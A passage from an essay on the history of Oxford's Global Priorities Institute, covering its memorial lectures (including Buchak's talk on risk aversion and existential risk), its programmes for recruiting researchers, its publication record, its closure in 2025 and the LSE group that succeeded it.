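Greaves introduced Stefánsson's 2021 Parfit lecture as the second, so there was no Parfit lecture in 2020. There seems to have been no Atkinson lecture that year either.

Ng's lecture, part of GPI's launch, was the closest of the Atkinson lectures to effective altruism. According to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, Ng proposed two priorities for the movement, making extinction less likely and improving the lives of animals. Later economists mostly spoke about their own fields. In an abstract published in the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2021* (2021), Jones warns that American growth could slow markedly because it has long relied on one-off gains such as rising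 education, but adds that AI might eventually replace human researchers and push growth up again. The Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022) announces Alger's talk on how natural selection can favour moral and altruistic preferences, and the abstract does not discuss how to use limited resources.

The last two Atkinson lectures were about AI. *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (Oxford Department of Economics, 2025) gives the title of Ely's lecture as "Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence", though the department had also advertised it as "Incentive-compatible information design".

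The philosophers' lectures were closer to GPI's questions. Russell discussed paradoxes that follow from counting benefits to future generations as much as benefits to people alive today, a principle that longtermists rely on. Nebel discussed the procreation asymmetry, the common view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no matching reason to create happy ones. Whether extinction would be a great loss depends partly on whether that view is right.

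Stefánsson's lecture drew on both Parfit and Atkinson. Parfit's "priority view" is that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, and Atkinson's formula is one exact version of this view. *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (Stefánsson 2021) showed that the formula has extreme consequences. Under it, if you would rather keep two people equally well off than let one gain 1% while the other loses 0.95%, you must also refuse to let half a population lose 20% of its welfare, even if the other half would gain an infinite amount. The result comes from *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2021). Nebel gave the 2025 lecture.

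### Buchak on risk and the far future

Buchak's lecture is the clearest example of how a talk could serve the field. She asked whether donors should support health programmes, which almost certainly do some good, or existential risk reduction, which will probably make no difference but could matter enormously.

The standard way to score a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A gamble with equal chances of 1, 2 and 3 units of value scores 2. You can also get this score by counting one unit you are certain to receive, a two-thirds chance of a second and a one-third chance of a third, since 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2. In the transcript from the Global Priorities Institute (2019), Buchak argues that a rational person who cares most about how badly things could go may give the second and third units less weight than their probabilities. Someone who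 squares the probabilities, for example, would score the gamble at 1 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 1.56.

Buchak distinguished "existential insurance", which makes a disaster such as nuclear war less likely, from an "existential lottery ticket", which makes a wonderful but improbable outcome, such as settling other galaxies, slightly more likely. Suppose a disaster worth −200 and a wonderful outcome worth +200 each have a 2% chance of happening, and the value is otherwise zero. A health programme adds 2 units whatever happens. Insurance lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and the lottery ticket raises the chance of the wonderful outcome by the same amount. On the standard method, all three are worth 2 units. For the person who squares probabilities, the health programme is still worth 2, but the insurance is worth about 3.9 and the lottery ticket only 0.1.

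This assumes that we know the probabilities, but the insurance might lower the risk by two points or not at all. Donors who give more weight to pessimistic estimates will value the insurance and the lottery ticket less, while the health programme keeps its value.

On the question of which attitudes donors should have, Buchak thought people could take risks for themselves that they may not take for others. Suppose an acquaintance hurts a shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do little good but no harm. You might try heat on your own shoulder, but you should use ice on the acquaintance's unless you know that they would take the risk. Even if heat would have helped, you can justify using ice because heat might have caused intense pain. The chance of relief would be a poor excuse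 for causing that pain.

We don't know how future people feel about risk, so Buchak concluded that we should be about as cautious for them as a reasonable person could be. She found no similar argument for pessimism about unknown probabilities. So if the three programmes have equal expected value, insurance ranks first, the health programme second and the lottery ticket last. A health programme with a much higher expected value could still rank above insurance. Buchak also left open how to combine the attitudes of many people who disagree about risk, which any policy for the far future would have to do.

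One of GPI's working groups had already studied the question in 2018, and Mogensen had used Buchak's own theory to argue that aversion to risk may favour longtermism, according to an update that November (Global Priorities Institute, 2018). In her lecture, Buchak said that philosophers had hardly discussed which attitudes to risk are morally right, and asked the audience for objections. She developed the material into a GPI working paper, *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (Buchak, 2022), which the journal *Utilitas* published. Steele took a different view in the 2023 Parfit lecture. According to the abstract in the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*, she argued that risk aversion as people ordinarily understand it is not a convincing moral reason for a choice.

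### What could a lecture do that a workshop couldn't?

A lecture could reach people who had never thought of joining the field. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) describes a free lecture open to anyone, whereas GPI chose who came to its workshops. Buchak expected both ethicists who disliked equations and economists who knew the mathematics, and spent much of her lecture explaining the theory so that both could follow. A workshop audience needed less introduction and could hear two full papers or several short ones in the hour and a quarter that a lecture took.

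The honour of a memorial lecture also gave established academics a reason to spend time on GPI's questions, even if they didn't share its priorities. Fleurbaey argued that a catastrophe can affect only some of the people who ever live, since it cannot erase the past. Extreme poverty already does the same, he said, so we should not worry only about the future. Greaves objected from the floor that the group affected by one might be far larger than the group affected by the other, and Fleurbaey agreed that the numbers matter. An economist listening would have heard a serious case on each side without having to accept GPI's view first.

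Most people who attend a lecture do nothing about it afterwards. GPI tried to keep some of them involved by holding smaller meetings the next day. Ng held a two-hour discussion and Buchak a one-hour discussion, which Greaves urged graduate students to attend. The Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022) invites all philosophy faculty and graduate students to a seminar with Russell at GPI's building.

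The timing may have helped too, since a visitor to Oxford could easily have gone to both the lecture and the workshop. From 2021 to 2024 most of the lectures were within two weeks of the June workshop, and Pummer spoke the day before the 2024 workshop began.

GPI also released some workshop talks to the public. *The multiverse and the veil* (Thomas, 2022) is a recording of a talk on population ethics from the June 2022 workshop, with a full transcript. People who did not attend could follow the argument, but they missed the informal discussion, which Greaves had found very useful for bringing collaborators together.

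## Did academics take up global priorities research?

Academics who enjoyed a workshop still needed time, money and often a supervisor before starting on a new subject. GPI offered a summer programme for early-career researchers, visits for senior ones, scholarships for Oxford doctoral students, and jobs for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate. It recruited philosophers easily but found economists harder to recruit, and most of the economists who worked on its questions did so from other universities.

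### A summer in Oxford

In 2018, GPI first ran its summer programme, which it later called the Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP). For 2019, it wanted applicants at or above the level of a strong graduate student in a top-ranked department. According to its *Call for Applications*, knowledge of effective altruism was helpful but not required. Applicants could send a detailed plan or just name the parts of the research agenda that interested them.

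Fourteen people visited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in summer 2019, for up to about eight weeks. Each worked closely with a GPI researcher on a project from or near the institute's research agenda. GPI said these projects were often unconnected to the visitors' earlier work. At the end, all the visitors presented their projects at a conference, and GPI gave a prize for the best write-up. A doctoral student could therefore try a new subject without giving up a thesis on another.

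The programme had 26 participants in 2021. By 2022 it lasted four weeks, and participants could also attend the June workshop, where they would meet more senior people.

In 2023 GPI merged the ECCP with a fellowship from the Forethought Foundation, which paid most participants £5,000. Fellows now wrote a project proposal instead of trying to finish a project in a month. GPI invited them back for a reunion the following June, and those who had finished their projects could present them at that year's workshop. This looks like an attempt to keep people working on the subject after they went home.

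GPI did not run the programme in 2024. Its director said the programme took up too much of the researchers' time and that most of the benefit came from a few outstanding participants, so GPI could run it less often and more selectively. The Forethought Foundation shut down the same year, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry. GPI planned the next programme for 15 June to 10 July 2025, three weeks before the institute closed, but it is unclear whether it took place.

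### Visitors and scholars

GPI had ten senior visitors in 2018–19 and eight in 2020–21. The eight, four from each discipline, took part remotely because of the pandemic. GPI reported that five of them were collaborating with its staff or pursuing projects of their own that fitted the agenda very closely. That is a high proportion, though GPI had presumably picked people who were already interested.

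GPI named its scholarships, like its lectures, after Parfit and Atkinson. From 2019 to 2023 it awarded at most two a year across philosophy and economics. GPI offered Parfit scholars, who were philosophers, their fees and at least £19,000 a year for three years, according to the Global Priorities Institute's page *The Parfit Scholarship*. It judged candidates partly on their potential contribution to the field over a whole career. The Global Priorities Institute said that it paid for the first two years of the Atkinson Scholarship and Oxford's Department of Economics paid for the rest. This is a modest sign of take-up, since another department was spending its own money on students working on GPI's questions.

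Some people took part at more than one stage. Michael Wulfsohn spoke at the July 2019 workshop and was later an Atkinson Scholar. Tomi Francis won GPI's Parfit prize as an Oxford doctoral student, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Memorial Prize Winners announced*, and later held a postdoctoral post at the institute. Harry Lloyd won GPI's graduate essay prize in 2021 and joined the ECCP the next summer while a doctoral student at Yale, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Meet our 2022 Summer Research Fellows* (2022). Lloyd is now at the University of North Carolina and still speaks at events in the field.

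GPI worried that it was missing talented people because most people in the field were white men. In 2020–21 it set targets for the share of women at its workshops and among its visitors. The targets were slightly above women's share in the two disciplines, and GPI met most of them.

### The trouble with economics

In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute said that building up economics had been harder because philosophers had founded the institute. It had already filled every philosophy place on the 2019 summer programme but still had places for economists. It then advertised for several economists to start in autumn 2019. The first two full-time economics postdocs, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020.

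The Global Priorities Institute had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021, and the next three postdocs it hired were all philosophers. A staff list from early 2025 has nine philosophers in research or leadership posts, two economics postdocs and three junior economists.

GPI may have made the shortage worse by how it defined the work. When it launched its predoctoral programme in economics, it discouraged applications from people who planned careers in mainstream development economics. It thought theory would be more useful than data at that stage, because there is little direct evidence about effects on very long timescales. But many of the interested economists were in development economics.

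Eva Vivalt, a development economist who became director after Greaves stepped down in 2022, called for more empirical work and a wider network of economists elsewhere in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt had once compiled estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to identify the best programme for each outcome, but found that the effects varied greatly from place to place. If effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied area, they should be even harder to predict where there is less evidence. Economists who test how people forecast, or how officials use evidence, could help.

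The predoctoral programme was a slower solution. Effective altruism had produced many keen young people with economics degrees, but the field had few senior economists to teach them. GPI expected to take two predoctoral researchers in the first year. They would spend one or two years as research assistants to GPI's staff and Oxford economists, which would help them get into a top doctoral programme. By the time GPI closed, it listed 14 placements, including Stanford, MIT, two at Chicago and two at the London School of Economics.

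GPI was plainly good at preparing people for these excellent universities. It may be too early to tell whether its alumni will work on global priorities, since a doctorate in economics often takes six years and even the first of them may only now be finishing.

### How much did outsiders publish?

In 2020–21, 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI attended its three online workshops, and 48 of them gave talks. Outsiders also contributed eight papers to GPI's working-paper series that year, one more than GPI said its own staff had produced. GPI said that several of the eight came fairly directly from contact with the institute, such as a visit.

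For the whole period, the best record is the publication list on GPI's closing page. It marks the names of staff and of research affiliates, who were mostly academics with posts elsewhere. Counting each work once gives these totals:

| Field | Works | With a staff author | With affiliates but no staff | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 101 | 84 | 0 | 17 |
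| Economics | 43 | 15 | 21 | 7 |
| Psychology | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 166 | 121 | 21 | 24 |

So 24 of the 166 works, about one in seven, have only outside authors. Some of these outsiders were close to GPI. Four of the philosophy works are by people who gave Parfit lectures, one is by Lloyd, and another is by Stefan Riedener, a former visitor. Marc Fleurbaey, who gave an Atkinson lecture and sat on GPI's advisory board, co-wrote one of the economics papers. It's often impossible to tell whether GPI drew these people into the field or invited them because they were already writing on its questions.

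In economics, nearly two-thirds of the works have no GPI staff author. By late 2024, GPI's director saw the economics and psychology teams as small bases for a network of outside researchers, and took the amount of work done elsewhere as a sign that the field had matured. The list supports this view for economics but not for philosophy, where staff wrote or co-wrote five out of six works. In psychology, one GPI researcher, Lucius Caviola, is an author of every work.

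The economics network was also small. Eight affiliates account for all 21 works in the affiliates column, and one of them, Philip Trammell, had been on GPI's own team in 2018. But some were well-established economists. Charles Jones, who gave the 2021 Atkinson lecture, published "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" in an American Economic Association journal in 2024. Dean Spears, who had argued for "short-termism", was another affiliate. The list includes articles in *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review*, *Ethics* and *Noûs*, although Michelle Hutchinson had feared that top journals might not want papers on such topics.

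The count doesn't measure how widely academics took up the field, because GPI compiled the list and included only staff, affiliates and people who put a paper in GPI's own series. An unaffiliated philosopher who published a reply to a GPI paper elsewhere would not be on it, and neither would most outside contributors to *Essays on Longtermism*. In 2021 GPI had promises of 33 chapters for that book, 29 of them from outsiders, but only four chapters are on the list, and each has a staff author.

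The staff marks are also rough. They include a 2020 paper that grew out of work Vivalt did on development programmes long before becoming director, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, although only one of its ten authors worked at GPI.

GPI began to design a better measure in 2021, but put the project on hold when its research manager resigned. In the meantime it relied on what it called "crude indicators", such as the number of papers published.

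### From working paper to book chapter

GPI's best-known paper is probably "The case for strong longtermism", which Greaves and MacAskill released as a working paper in 2019. Strong longtermism is the view that in many decisions, the option that looks best given the information we have is one of the few that look best for the very long-run future. If this holds for a foundation choosing among a hundred grants, the best grant overall will be among the handful with the best long-run effects, so the foundation can often ignore the short-run effects.

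Other GPI philosophers replied almost at once. Christian Tarsney examined the objection that long-run effects may be so hard to predict that short-run effects determine which option is best. Greaves and MacAskill had suggested that when enough is at stake, we ought to choose the best option. Andreas Mogensen questioned the step from what would be best to what we ought to do.

Outsiders joined in later. Greaves and MacAskill had claimed that their argument holds up under different views about aggregation, the question of whether many small benefits to different people can add up to outweigh a large harm to one person. In a 2022 GPI working paper, Karri Heikkinen used views that deny this to challenge strong longtermism. Emma Curran published "Longtermism and Aggregation" in a philosophy journal in 2025.

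The original paper came out as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, six years after the working paper. Since Greaves co-edited the book, the paper's inclusion is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of it. The replies are better evidence that philosophers found the thesis worth arguing about.

GPI's annual reports suggest that the paper came from the institute's own working groups, in which researchers discussed a topic together and then ranked the articles they might write about it. The reports don't connect the paper with the workshops. One group was studying objections to longtermism in 2018, before the first numbered workshop in March 2019. Comments from workshop participants could still have shaped later drafts. But the institute's central argument seems to have started with its staff, and the events probably contributed more by attracting people who would respond to it.

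### The closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason on its closing page, and neither the Faculty of Philosophy nor GPI's funders seem to have published one.

The institute had been doing less for newcomers for some time. It awarded no scholarships after 2023 and ran no summer programme in 2024. In late 2024 Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a GPI philosopher, was to be acting director. Vivalt said that money was tighter than before, but also that GPI had several funders and that the public record of grants was misleading. These facts do not explain why the institute closed.

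The closure of FHI, GPI's older neighbour in the faculty, is a poor guide to why GPI closed. FHI closed in April 2024 and blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes years of conflict, including a freeze on FHI's hiring from late 2020. GPI was able to build a psychology team after Vivalt took over, while that freeze was still in force, so the faculty evidently didn't treat the two institutes alike.

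### What continued

The Parfit lecture has outlasted GPI, at least officially. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual 2025-26 report* (2026) still gives the lecture's aim as encouraging philosophers to work on topics related to global priorities research. It describes the lecture as "biannual", which probably means every two years, so the next would be in 2027. Jacob Nebel's June 2025 lecture had just over 700 YouTube views when the report came out.

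GPI's most direct successor is the Global Priorities Research Group at LSE, the London School of Economics, which LSE announced in 2026 and Mogensen leads. LSE's job advertisement, *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, offers two four-year postdoctoral posts. The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Hutchinson had planned the same division of time for GPI's staff in 2017.

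The group is also reviving the workshops. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* announces a meeting at LSE in December 2026 on philosophical questions about advanced AI, different kinds of minds and how to set priorities. At least seven of the eight speakers announced so far had an earlier connection with GPI. Greaves and Tarsney worked there, and Lloyd came through the ECCP. Heather Browning spoke at the July 2019 workshop, and three others have written papers with GPI staff. None of the eight is an economist.
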